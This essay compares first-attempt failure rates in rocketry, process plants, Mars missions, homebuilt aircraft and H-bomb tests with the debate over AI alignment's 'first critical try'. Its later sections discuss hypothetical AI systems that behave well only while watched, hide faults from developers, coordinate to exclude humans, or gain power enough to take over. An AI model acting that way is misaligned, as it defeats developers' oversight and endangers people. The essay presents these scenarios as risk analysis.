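SpaceX chose to fly Starship early and accept losses. The first complete vehicle failed after four minutes in April 2023, and its engines tore up the concrete beneath the launch pad. Twelve more suborbital flights followed before Starship reached orbit on 28 September 2026, almost three and a half years later.

SpaceX planned the orbital flight so that a fault would do little harm. Starship would first enter a path that led safely back to the Indian Ocean, and would fire an engine again to reach orbit only if controllers judged the vehicle healthy. Foust (2026) reports in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* that one of the upper stage's six engines shut down during the climb. A SpaceX commentator announced that the attempt to reach orbit was cancelled, but controllers then went ahead because the rest of the mission did not need that engine. A 19-second burn put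 Starship into orbit, where it released 26 working satellites. SpaceX had planned about six orbits but brought Starship down after fewer than two.

The Saturn V reached orbit on its first flight and Starship on its fourteenth, but the programmes had different aims. NASA threw away every Saturn V stage, whereas SpaceX wants to reuse both of Starship's. Engineers cannot reproduce a full re-entry on the ground, so SpaceX would have needed more flights to test it even if the first had reached orbit. By September 2026, SpaceX had recovered several boosters and landed an upper stage on target in the ocean. It also used the orbital flight to test the booster's limits, deliberately burning all the liquid oxygen left in its main tank on the way back, according to David (2026) in *SpaceX Report*.

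Starship's engines were still not fully reliable after thirteen flights. Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026) reports that two of the 39 engines shut down early during the climb on the twelfth flight. Two also did so on the fourteenth. These engines were a new version first used on the twelfth flight. None of the 65 F-1 engines that flew on Saturn Vs failed. Starship can tolerate engine failures by running its other engines for longer. SpaceX therefore relies partly on spare engines, whereas NASA tried to make each F-1 almost certain to work.

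It is also unclear whether flying early saved time. Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026) describes the orbital flight as the end of a decade of development. NASA first launched the Saturn V less than six and a half years after it began spending money on it, but more than 300,000 people worked on the rocket and spacecraft.

### Failure as a choice

Lee Solid, who worked for the engine maker Rocketdyne, recalls in Smithsonian magazine that for a while about every other Atlas launch blew up. Engineers gathered the wreckage, worked out the cause and launched another. He thought this approach was impossible with the Saturn V, because an explosion would also have destroyed the pad. Yet SpaceX has learned this way with Starship, which has more than twice the Saturn V's thrust. A larger rocket makes each failure more expensive, but a developer can still choose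 to learn from failed flights if it can quickly replace the rocket and repair the pad.

The loss in April 2023 is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX lacked ability. By then it had launched Falcon 9 more than 200 times. SpaceX accepted the risk of failure, but it did not intend to lose several engines or wreck the pad, and better preparation could have prevented at least the damage to the pad.

Developers' decisions before a launch are better evidence of what they expected than their statements after a failure, when they have a reason to describe the lost rocket as a useful test. Starship carried no payload on its first flight, and Musk had publicly given it about a 50% chance of success. Japan's space agency put a valuable Earth observation satellite on the first H3, so it clearly meant that flight to succeed. Falcon 1's first flight also carried a satellite, built at the US Air Force Academy,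 so its loss is hard to explain as a deliberate experiment.

A satellite owner choosing a rocket can ignore this distinction, because a failed launch loses the satellite either way. The distinction matters more for estimating how often engineers can get a new design right the first time when they try as hard as they can. The overall failure rate is probably too high for that estimate, since it includes developers who could have tested more and chose not to.

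Nobody knows how much too high it is, because no one has developed the same rocket both ways. The nearest comparison is between two SpaceX rockets. Falcon 9 reached orbit on its first flight in 2010, while Starship failed on its first flight 13 years later, when SpaceX had far more experience. The change of approach may explain this, but Starship was also much larger and harder to build.

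## First attempts in other fields of engineering

First attempts in other fields have failed at rates from under 1% to almost 90%, compared with 43% for new rockets since 2010. The range is partly due to definitions of failure, which differ even more between fields than between counts of rocket failures.

### Pioneer process plants

The most detailed count covers chemical and mineral plants. In the late 1970s the US Department of Energy wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts for synthetic fuel plants, which would make oil from coal or shale. Too few of these existed to study, so *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a report for the research organisation RAND, used data from 34 companies on 44 broadly similar plants in the United States and Canada. Most of these plants included technology new to commercial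 production.

New plants need a few months to reach steady output, so Merrow and colleagues measured average output from the seventh to the twelfth month after start-up. Companies usually assumed that a plant would produce 85% to 95% of its designed output. Of the 43 plants with output records, 22 produced less than 85%, a failure rate of 51%. Ten plants produced about half of their designed output or less. Companies permanently lowered the rated capacity of many of the worst plants, and most reported losing money on them.

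Plants with more new technology generally did worse. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94% of their designed output, and the other 34 averaged 66%. Merrow and colleagues fitted a formula for a plant's output as a percentage of its design:

output = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S

N is the number of steps that are new to commercial use. B is the percentage of the heat and mass balance equations that are based on data from earlier plants instead of theory. These equations track the energy and material flowing through each step. W is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble waste handling caused during development. S is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 if it doesn't.

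The formula predicts that a liquids plant with one new step, 70% of its equations based on earlier plants, and a waste rating of 2 will produce 91% of its designed output. It predicts 39% for a solids plant with three new steps, 25% of its equations based on earlier plants, and the same waste rating.

The formula accounts for about 90% of the variation in output among these plants. But Merrow and colleagues fitted it to the same plants, so it would probably fit others less well. The companies also chose which plants to offer. RAND asked them not to pick a plant just because its cost or performance had been unusual, but some companies may still have left out their worst failures.

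### Missions to Mars

The Soviet Union first tried to reach Mars in 1960, and its first nine attempts failed, according to The Space Report's *Mars Missions*. NASA's first attempt, Mariner 3, failed on 5 November 1964 because its fairing did not separate. Mariner 4, launched 23 days later, made the first successful flyby. The *List of missions to Mars* lists it as the only success among the first eight attempts by any country, a failure rate of 88%.

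Five of those seven failures happened during launch, before the spacecraft left Earth orbit, so the early Mars record partly repeats the rocket record. Only three of the eight spacecraft were sent towards Mars, and two of them lost contact with Earth before arriving.

Counting only each country's or agency's first attempt to reach Mars gives a lower failure rate, 4 in 7. By 2021, the Soviet Union, the United States, Japan and China had failed on their first attempt, while ESA, India and the United Arab Emirates had succeeded. Two of these classifications are debatable. China's first probe was a passenger on a Russian spacecraft that never left Earth orbit, and its first independent mission, Tianwen-1, succeeded. ESA's Mars Express reached Mars orbit, but the lander it carried was lost. The three that succeeded all used established families of rockets and could learn from decades of other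 countries' missions.

### First flights of homebuilt aircraft

Amateur builders in the United States completed about 10,400 aircraft between 2007 and 2016. According to KITPLANES's *Homebuilt Accidents*, 78 of them had an accident on their first flight, a rate of 0.75%. The count includes only accidents recorded by the National Transportation Safety Board. An accident counts as a first-flight accident if the board's report describes it as one or if the aircraft had flown for two hours or less.

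This is a low rate for one of the riskier parts of aviation. Amateur-built aircraft made up nearly 10% of the US general aviation fleet in 2011 but had 21% of its fatal accidents, according to the NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). First flights are still much more dangerous than later ones. KITPLANES estimates that 0.9% of homebuilt aircraft have an accident in a year, during which they fly about 50 hours on average. A first flight that lasts an hour is therefore about 40 times as risky as an average hour. Builders' mistakes cause more than 20% of first-flight accidents but only 5% of all accidents to homebuilt aircraft.

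Wood (2012), in *NTSB*, reports that 10 of the 102 accidents in 2011 involving aircraft built by their owners happened on first flights. Builders complete about 1,040 aircraft a year, so these ten accidents imply that about 1% of first flights, rather than 10%, ended in an accident. This is close to the KITPLANES figure.

Most of these aircraft are new copies of designs that others have already flown, so their accident rate is a poor guide to new types of aircraft. Autocar's *Disasters* describes ten types that crashed on their first flight, including Northrop's XP-79B. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the new types that landed safely.

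The table compares the counts.

| Field | First attempts | Definition of failure | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars missions, 1960 to 1964 | 8 | Did not complete a flyby or landing | 7 | 88% |
| First Mars mission by each country or agency | 7 | Spacecraft did not complete its main mission at Mars | 4 | 57% |
| Pioneer process plants | 43 | Under 85% of designed output in months 7 to 12 | 22 | 51% |
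| New rockets since 2010 | 51 | Payload did not reach a usable orbit | 22 | 43% |
| Homebuilt aircraft, 2007 to 2016 | About 10,400 | Reported accident on first flight | 78 | 0.75% |

The gap between homebuilt aircraft and rockets is smaller when new copies of familiar aircraft are compared with new copies of familiar rockets. An expendable rocket is always on its first flight, even if the design is decades old. About 5.5% of all orbital launches have failed, and in 2026 about 2% of launches of existing rockets failed, although some of those reused boosters. These rates are roughly three to seven times the rate for homebuilt aircraft, compared with almost 60 times for new rockets.

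### Castle Bravo and other hydrogen bomb tests

A first full-scale trial can also be far more powerful than theory predicts. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb produced 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons.

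The first American hydrogen bomb, tested in 1952, used liquid deuterium as fuel and weighed 82 tons. Bravo used a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, which made a much lighter bomb possible. Neutrons from the explosion turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses with the deuterium. Only 40% of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6. The designers expected the other 60%, lithium-7, to be inert. But the fastest neutrons made tritium from it too, so the bomb had much more usable fuel than they had calculated.

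J. Carson Mark, who led theoretical design at Los Alamos, had suggested that the yield might be up to 20% higher than predicted, but it was 150% higher. His allowance was reasonable for ordinary errors in the calculation, but the calculation had left out an important reaction, so repeating it more precisely would not have helped.

Fallout from the Bravo test spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Bravo still succeeded as a weapon test, and the United States soon put the design into production. The FAA's distinction between a failed mission and a danger to the public would apply here too.

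Bravo was the first of six tests in the Castle series, and the yields of most of the others also differed greatly from their original forecasts. The table gives yields in megatons. Yankee has no original forecast because scientists replaced the planned device with another.

| Test | Original forecast | Revised forecast | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 | None | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 | 8 | 11 |
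| Koon | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| Union | 3 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 6.9 |
| Yankee | None | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1 to 3 | 1.7 |

Only Nectar came close to its original forecast. The revised forecasts were more accurate, and Union and Nectar fell within their ranges, but Romeo and Yankee still exceeded theirs by about 40%. Koon, which came from a different laboratory, produced only 7% of its revised forecast because its fuel heated up too early, a design fault unrelated to lithium-7.

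### First versions of major technologies

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), a review from AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, covers a much wider range of technologies. Korzekwa concluded that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value but usually improves quickly.

The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a short message and failed completely after three weeks. The first aircraft to fly across the Atlantic crash-landed in Ireland, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin did not produce enough of it to save the first patient.

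Some of these would count as successes in a pass-or-fail record, because the steamship and the aircraft crossed the ocean and the cable carried messages. Korzekwa's pattern is about how useful first versions are, so it can't be compared directly with rocket failure rates.

The examples are also not representative. They came mostly from an AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in technological progress, which collected suggestions from the public and then focused on technologies with clear measures of progress. These were mainly famous technologies that eventually worked, so the sample leaves out inventions that never worked. It may also miss modest inventions that were useful from the start. Korzekwa looked for some counterexamples but did not analyse them statistically, and thought there was roughly a 50% chance that at least one of the review's four patterns was mostly wrong.

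Korzekwa's explanation is plausible even without a reliable rate. Inventors trying to reach a milestone usually improve the one quality they need most and sacrifice others. For example, engineers adapting a First World War bomber to cross the Atlantic needed range and could give up its ability to carry bombs. The clearest exception Korzekwa found was the first nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little nuclear material, so its scientists solved many practical problems before their first test.

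### Four features of a first attempt

Four features could explain part of the difference between fields: whether engineers can test the whole system before relying on it, whether they can raise its performance in steps, whether the design has enough margin to survive a mistake, and whether operators can stop an attempt without losing the system.

| Field | Test of the whole system beforehand | Performance raised in steps | Margin | Safe abort |
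|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homebuilt aircraft | On the ground, and others have usually flown the design | Yes | Fairly large | Usually |
| Process plants | Usually only at a smaller scale | Yes | Some, if equipment is oversized | Usually |
| New rockets | Engines and stages on stands | Rarely | Small | Rarely after liftoff |
| Early Mars missions | Not in flight conditions | No | Small | No |
| Hydrogen bomb tests | No | Only between tests | Mainly distance from people | Not after detonation |

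Test pilots use all four on new types of aircraft. *First Flight Anomalies of Recent First Article Manned and UAV Aircraft* (Martin and Rabens, 2023) describes problems from recent first flights and the tests before them. During taxi tests of a large bomber before its first flight, a heat exchanger overheated because lint from factory workers' coveralls had clogged the fuel filters. Engineers kept taxiing the aircraft to slosh the fuel around and cleaning the filters until no more lint appeared.

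Faults that appeared in the air were often manageable too. On one first flight, a fuel tank was not feeding properly, so the control room told the pilot to return and land. On another, a fighter's nose wheel stuck at an angle after takeoff. The pilot landed on the main wheels, briefly lowered the nose to straighten the wheel, took off again and then landed normally. Neither flight would count as a crash, but a rocket with a fuel feed problem might not have reached orbit.

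These precautions do not catch every problem. Martin and Rabens also describe a homebuilt amphibious aircraft whose first flight was uneventful, but whose engine failed during the climb on its second flight, killing those on board. Manufacturing debris had clogged the fuel filter, which nobody had inspected after the first flight.

Mars missions can't turn back, but NASA made a single failure less damaging by building spacecraft in pairs. NASA lost Mariner 8 in a launch failure in 1971, but Mariner 8's twin, Mariner 9, became the first spacecraft to orbit another planet, according to NASA. A twin would not have protected against a design error that both spacecraft shared, like the one in Ariane 5's guidance units.

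The four features fit the highest and lowest failure rates in the comparison. Homebuilt aircraft have all four to some degree and rarely crash on their first flights, while the early Mars missions had almost none of them and nearly always failed. This is weak support because the comparison covers so few fields and the features tend to occur together. Homebuilt aircraft designs were also mostly familiar, which could largely explain their low accident rate.

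### Process plants and the first atomic bomb

Process plants fit the explanation badly. Operators can start a plant slowly, run it below capacity and shut it down if something goes wrong, yet about half of the pioneer plants failed. This is partly because Merrow and colleagues measured failure by lost production. A safe shutdown protects workers and equipment, but it doesn't make the process work, so the plant still loses production. The failure rate would probably have been much lower if they had counted only explosions and ruined plants.

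The definition cannot explain the differences between plants. Of the 15 plants that mainly processed solids, 13 missed the 85% target, compared with 9 of the 28 that processed liquids or gases. If the type of material made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. Operators could run both types of plant in steps and shut them down.

Engineers knew less beforehand about the solids plants than about the others. On average, only 26% of the solids plants' heat and mass balance equations came from earlier plants, compared with 69% for the others. Merrow and colleagues suspected that engineers had a much poorer theoretical understanding of how solids behave. Prior knowledge may therefore matter at least as much as the four features.

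Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between the type or size of a company's test facilities and the performance of its full-scale plant. Pilot plants may still have helped, because companies may build the most elaborate ones for the processes they trust least. Testing could then improve a risky process but only bring its results up to average.

The first atomic bomb is an exception because it worked in its first test, Trinity, in July 1945, even though scientists could not detonate the complete bomb beforehand, increase its yield gradually, or stop the explosion once it began. Korzekwa notes that their forecasts of the yield varied widely and that some expected the bomb to fail.

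Scientists had been able to test the most doubtful part separately. The bomb compressed a plutonium core with conventional explosives, which had to go off at almost exactly the same time. The scientists practised this repeatedly with other materials in place of the plutonium. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima used a simpler mechanism and worked without any full nuclear test. Tests of parts can be enough if they cover the main uncertainty, but it is hard to know in advance whether they do. Bravo's designers, for example, did not know that lithium-7 was a source of uncertainty.

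### The ball and cup workshop

*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes a workshop exercise about this problem. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, designed it as a metaphor for building advanced AI. Participants see a metal ball and a flexible toy-car ramp on a table. They must place a cup on the floor to catch the ball after it rolls down the ramp and flies off the edge. They can measure anything and do partial runs, but they get only one complete run. Wentworth discourages tests that cover more than about half of the full run.

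The account describes two participants and is based on several real sessions. The first, Alison, calculates the ball's speed from the height of the ramp. If all the energy from a drop of height h went into forward motion, the speed would be √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. She gets a speed of 3.4 metres per second and a landing point 0.8 metres away, then remembers that a rolling ball also uses energy to spin.

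For a solid ball rolling without slipping, two-sevenths of the energy goes into spin. This lowers the speed by about 15%, to √(10gh/7), and moves the landing point in to about 0.68 metres. Alison allows for the spin, but the ball still misses the cup. She had noticed the ramp bending but decided it couldn't matter much.

The second participant, Robert, films the ball falling and confirms that standard physics predicts its path through the air. He then films it rolling down the ramp, stops it at the bottom and measures its speed from the video frames. The measured speed already includes the effects of spin, friction and bending, so he doesn't have to calculate them. At the last moment he moves the cup half an inch further out. The ball goes in and knocks the cup over, which counts as a success.

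Wentworth estimated that 5% to 15% of attempts succeed, and that about half of those successes are luck. One person got the right answer through an arithmetic error of a factor of two. Wentworth recalled about four attempts that measured the speed from video, of which about half succeeded. One group failed after two members compromised by averaging the measured speed with a calculated one. These figures are too rough to compare with the engineering counts because they are an organiser's recollections and don't include the total number of teams.

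The ball lands in nearly the same place each time, so most participants fail because they have the wrong model of the ramp. This makes the exercise more like Castle Bravo than a random equipment failure. The exercise is also unusually easy to divide into parts, because participants can predict where the ball will land almost entirely from its speed and direction as it leaves the ramp.

The rules also affect the success rate. In a comment on the account, another workshop organiser said that rolling the ball all the way down the ramp felt like cheating, because participants could easily think the rules forbade it. That test covers all of the difficult part and leaves only a simple calculation. When the organiser asked whether people could succeed without it, Wentworth replied that this seemed much harder. The organiser suggested awarding more points to participants whose tests used less of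 the ramp.

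## Arguments from rockets to advanced AI

Wentworth's ball and cup exercise is practice for what AI researchers call the first critical try, the first use of an AI system so powerful that nobody could undo a serious failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people are on course to fail on that try. To explain why, he and others have compared alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, to launching rockets and space probes.

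### Four premises

The argument from failed rockets to advanced AI runs as follows:

1. First attempts at new, complex systems often fail.
2. If people keep building more capable AI, some use of it will be the first that could kill or permanently disempower humanity if it went wrong.
3. Nobody could undo that failure and try again.
4. Earlier, weaker systems differ too much from that one for experience with them to remove the risk.

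If all four are true, the first critical try carries a serious risk of permanent catastrophe. The size of that risk depends on how often first attempts fail and how much developers can learn beforehand.

The record of first flights supports premise 1. It also somewhat supports premise 4, since software that had worked for years on Ariane 4 destroyed Ariane 5. It isn't evidence for or against premises 2 and 3, because people could build another rocket after every failure.

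A try can be critical without being dangerous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water. Someone killed by poisoned water can't learn from the mistake, but bottled water is almost never poisoned. Premises 2 and 3 therefore don't imply that failure is likely unless premises 1 and 4 also hold.

### From missing theory to failed rockets

Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) is a dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but no calculus and no theory of gravity. Beth, a researcher, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't arrive there, because nobody knows how to work out its path. She studies the simpler question of how fast an ideal cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle an airless Earth. Alfonso, a sceptic, objects that nobody plans to fire spaceplanes out of cannons and that pilots can steer as they go. Beth answers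 that current ideas have about a 0% chance of reaching the Moon, and that her research is an attempt to improve those odds.

Yudkowsky uses the dialogue to explain that he thinks AI research lacks basic theory. His argument does not involve failure rates. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, another text about MIRI's work, uses a similar analogy. It divides a Moon mission into leaving the Earth safely, choosing a landing site, and working out how to reach it, and only the last of these corresponds to alignment.

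The record of first flights is relevant almost entirely to the first of those jobs. Rocket engineers have a sound theory of trajectories, yet 43% of new rockets since 2010 failed on their first flight. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to rocketry without the physics should therefore expect AI developers to do worse than rocket developers.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The first critical try is central to the paper's argument. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, a bad enough mistake would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He thinks researchers could solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited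 retries, and that most of the danger comes from not having them.

Yudkowsky also defends premise 4 there. Developers have to train a system where its mistakes are harmless and then rely on it where they are not. Some faults may appear only in the second setting. For example, a system may behave well in training because it knows its developers are watching. If this fault appears after about half of the others have, the remaining half will first appear in systems that already hide their faults. Developers could try to provoke these later faults early, in a laboratory. For that to be enough, they would have to foresee every dangerous fault, reproduce it, and find a repair that also works on the stronger system.

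People began citing actual rocket failures in arguments about AI after Starship's first flight in April 2023. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that someone whose most powerful rocket doesn't reach orbit and land safely the first time is "not qualified to run an AGI company", and that no other human is either. *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* (Zvi, 2023) describes the tweet's poor reception. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, replied that SpaceX's plan did not depend on succeeding the first time, and the investor Paul Graham replied that the two cases involved completely different risks.

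Yudkowsky then said that SpaceX had been right not to aim for a perfect first flight. He argued that a species able to build a superintelligence correctly on its first attempt, in a hurry, would find a flawless first Starship flight easy. Starship's loss is only weak evidence that humans lack this ability, because SpaceX had chosen to accept the risk of failure.

A commenter on Zvi's post turned this objection into a question about cost. If avoiding every failure added 10% to the cost of developing a rocket, the commenter argued, a society could manage the same for AI. Doubling the cost would be a problem but nowhere near doom, and a tenfold increase would require a difficult political solution. The commenter thought Starship's loss showed only that avoiding failure costs at least 1% more, or perhaps 10%. Another commenter expected costs to rise much faster, and thought cutting the risk from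 10% to 1% would take ten times the money and time.

The Saturn V's successful first flight and troubled second one suggest that heavy spending improves the odds but does not guarantee success.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose examples include failed space probes. They worry about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would reason and plan far better than any human, and they want to suspend all efforts to build it. A review in Lawfare stresses that no existing AI system worries them.

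### Viking 1 and Mars Observer

In May 2026, Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which describes two of NASA's Mars missions in detail. The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. NASA had prepared for trouble by designing it to receive new software from Earth. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to manage the battery better, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

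Yudkowsky concludes that a distant machine is harder to fix than a car on Earth, even if it has a system for correcting mistakes, because that system can itself fail. Developers who plan to patch or shut down an AI system if it misbehaves could face the same problem.

Viking 1 is still an odd example of a failed first attempt, because it landed safely and worked for years. It illustrates premise 3 rather than premise 1, and it cannot show how often remote repairs go wrong. Engineers have successfully updated many other spacecraft, including Voyager 1, which they repaired in 2024 from about 24 billion kilometres away.

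Mars Observer is a better example of failure despite careful preparation. It cost $813 million and launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, built up in the pipes, and exploded when the spacecraft prepared for its arrival.

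NASA could draw on earlier probes, tests in vacuum chambers, exact physical laws, good models of how the parts behaved, and years of planning. None of these reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. Yudkowsky argues that the mission came close to success because of what NASA knew, but that this knowledge still wasn't enough.

One loss cannot show how often such preparation is inadequate, and Yudkowsky chose the case because it failed. NASA also had another chance, flying copies of several of the lost instruments on Mars Global Surveyor, which launched in 1996 and reached Mars orbit. Yudkowsky accepts that the loss was final only for the people who had staked their careers on that mission.

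He uses a third case, the French defences of 1940, to argue that an effort with many separate parts can still be a single try. France had learned from the First World War and fortified much of its border. French commanders expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, and probably a week, leaving time to move troops there. The Germans got through faster. French soldiers fought many battles, but France could not go back and rebuild its defences.

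A commenter on the essay pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Having only one try makes failure more serious, but does not determine how likely it is.

### Learning from weaker systems

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often blurs this with the claim that researchers can't learn anything about alignment before it. Christiano expects them to learn a lot from experiments, including ones on small models built to show alignment failures. He thinks the danger is that nothing will force companies to solve the problem before they build something more powerful. He therefore thinks the first critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one.

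Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics and now an AI safety researcher, made a similar criticism in 2022. He thought the phrase "first critical try" downplayed trial and error on the other tries. AI systems might try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to study the problem.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the 2026 essay appeared, quoted both criticisms in a comment on *Irretrievability* and thought they misrepresented its argument. Another commenter said Yudkowsky was asking whether researchers will learn enough, and had never denied that they would learn something. The commenter compared this to asking whether people will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, which isn't answered by explaining that selling paintings brings in money.

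This logic is right, but Yudkowsky's historical examples cannot show how far work with weaker systems changes the chance of catastrophe. Marks responded in 2026 that each new level of AI capability brings some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can substantially change that chance. He found nothing in the essay that changed his view of how useful that work would be.

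Experienced rocket developers fail on about 28% of first flights and new entrants on about 72%, so experience seems to carry over well from one rocket to the next, though it doesn't remove the risk. AI could do better or worse, because nobody knows whether moving from a weaker AI system to a dangerous one is like moving from one rocket to the next.

The size of that step is in dispute. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as capabilities gradually rise, so that no single jump is drastic. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes the same point with OpenAI's models, arguing that methods only have to carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to the next model, rather than all the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4.

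Rockets offer some support for this, because modified versions of existing rockets fail less often than new designs. But a commenter replied that small steps give little protection against a system working against its developers, because it may act before they can adapt. Another commenter worried that current tests work partly because models are not yet good enough at hiding bad behaviour. If so, the tests will become less reliable as models improve and testing becomes more important.

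Yudkowsky estimates that half of the faults will appear only after systems have begun to hide them. Christiano replies that the later faults make no difference if researchers fail to solve deception, because they have already lost, and that if they do solve it, they can study those faults without systems hiding them. This seems right if the solution also works on stronger systems, but a repair that works on today's models might not.

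### Retries before the critical use

An AI company can also give itself more tries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a plan to look for the cause when tests show signs of misalignment, rewind the later stages of training, and try again. It would repeat this until the system seems well aligned or repeated failures show that the plan isn't working. This is an advantage over rocket developers, who can't rewind a failed launch.

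How much retries help depends on the tests. Suppose that half of all training attempts produce an aligned system, and that the tests pass every aligned system and catch 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 attempts, 50 aligned and 5 misaligned systems would pass on average, so an accepted system would have a 9% chance of being misaligned. If only 5% of attempts produced an aligned system, 5 aligned and 9.5 misaligned systems would pass, and that chance would be 66%. More attempts would raise the chance that some system passes without making a passing system any safer.

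Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, but *Have we already lost?*, an essay from April 2026, says it is plausible that many test results still carry over to real use. It adds that practical, improvised alignment methods have kept working for longer than some people expected.

### One critical try, several or none

Carlsmith questions premise 2. He defines an AI system, or a group of them, as having a decisive strategic advantage if it could kill or disempower all humans by trying to. The first time AI systems have such an advantage would be a first critical try, because from then on people would depend on how the systems choose to act. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AI systems could come to have this advantage.

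| Type of advantage | What a takeover would require | Prospects for preventing the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Best, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordinated | Several agents try together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Correlated, short term | Many agents seek power separately within a short period | Harder still, because cutting communication between agents would not prevent it |
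| Correlated, long term | Many agents seek power separately over a longer period | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI agent from ever gaining the first type of advantage. They could do this by spreading power widely and improving defences against cyberattacks and other threats. If development continues unchecked, he expects that some group of AI agents will eventually be able to take over by coordinating. People might also pass one of these points without noticing, whereas a rocket's liftoff is obvious.

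Yudkowsky responds to the related proposal that several superintelligences could keep one another in check. He argues that if the whole scheme fails, everyone dies, so it is a plan for surviving the critical try, not for avoiding it. He also expects superintelligences to make agreements with one another that exclude humans.

This dispute is partly about words. Carlsmith would say that strong enough defences eliminate a critical try of the first type, while Yudkowsky would count building those defences as part of the try. Either way, defences help if they make a failure less likely to be permanent.

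There could also be more than one critical try. A comment on *Irretrievability*, apparently by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes successive generations of AI, each building and testing the next. If the only difficulty were getting one critical try right, with the usual level of optimism, he would put the chance of failure at about one in three. Two independent tries at those odds would bring the chance of at least one failure to 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. He raises his estimate further, to 80% or 90% if companies keep to their current plans, because they are racing one another and understand their systems poorly.

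### The case for success at the first attempt

*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that the first critical try need not be the first attempt at solving alignment. Engineers don't build a bridge 100 times to make sure it is safe, because they can rely on a good enough blueprint. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worked out that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Researchers might likewise fail many times at an alignment method before anyone builds the system that needs it. The essay also argues that companies will invest in understanding their systems, because customers want AI they can control.

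With the atmosphere calculation, people got a critical question right without a trial. But nine years later, the designers of Castle Bravo relied on a calculation that left out an important reaction. Bridge builders work with familiar materials and well-tested theory. Bridges and the atmosphere calculation show that people can succeed on the first try when they understand the system well, and the disagreement is over whether AI developers will understand theirs well enough.

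A commenter replied that the many failed probes in Yudkowsky and Soares's book make it unreasonable to treat success as the default. This is a fair objection to that view, but the essay's title claims only that success is plausible.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly argues that the book's case is not completely false but does not justify such confidence. In one of its hopeful scenarios, developers first create AI agents as trustworthy and competent as the best people alive, then direct them to solve alignment for much more powerful systems. This would make the first step smaller, since the agents would be close to human ability. But developers would have to trust them with very broad powers, so the first step could itself be a critical try.

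### Multiplying the factors

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system's first critical try is as likely to fail as a new rocket's first flight. The risk of permanent catastrophe is then that probability multiplied by the chance that a failure is irreversible. The table uses failure rates of 0.10 (from NASA's count of experienced developers' new and modified rockets), 0.45 (close to the rate for all new rockets) and 0.73 (for new entrants from 1980 to 2002). The chances of irreversibility are invented.

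| First-attempt failure rate | 1% irreversible | 10% irreversible | 50% irreversible | 90% irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.45 | 0.45% | 4.5% | 22.5% | 40.5% |
| 0.73 | 0.73% | 7.3% | 36.5% | 65.7% |

Moving from the lowest failure rate in the table to the highest multiplies the risk by about seven, while raising the chance that a failure is irreversible from 1% to 90% multiplies it by 90. The disagreement over whether people could recover from a failure therefore affects the risk in the table far more than the choice of rockets does.

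The rocket record gives no information about that second factor. None of the 22 failed first flights since 2010 stopped other people from building rockets, but rockets have no means of preventing the next attempt. The closest the record comes to an irreversible failure is a company running out of money after its rocket fails.

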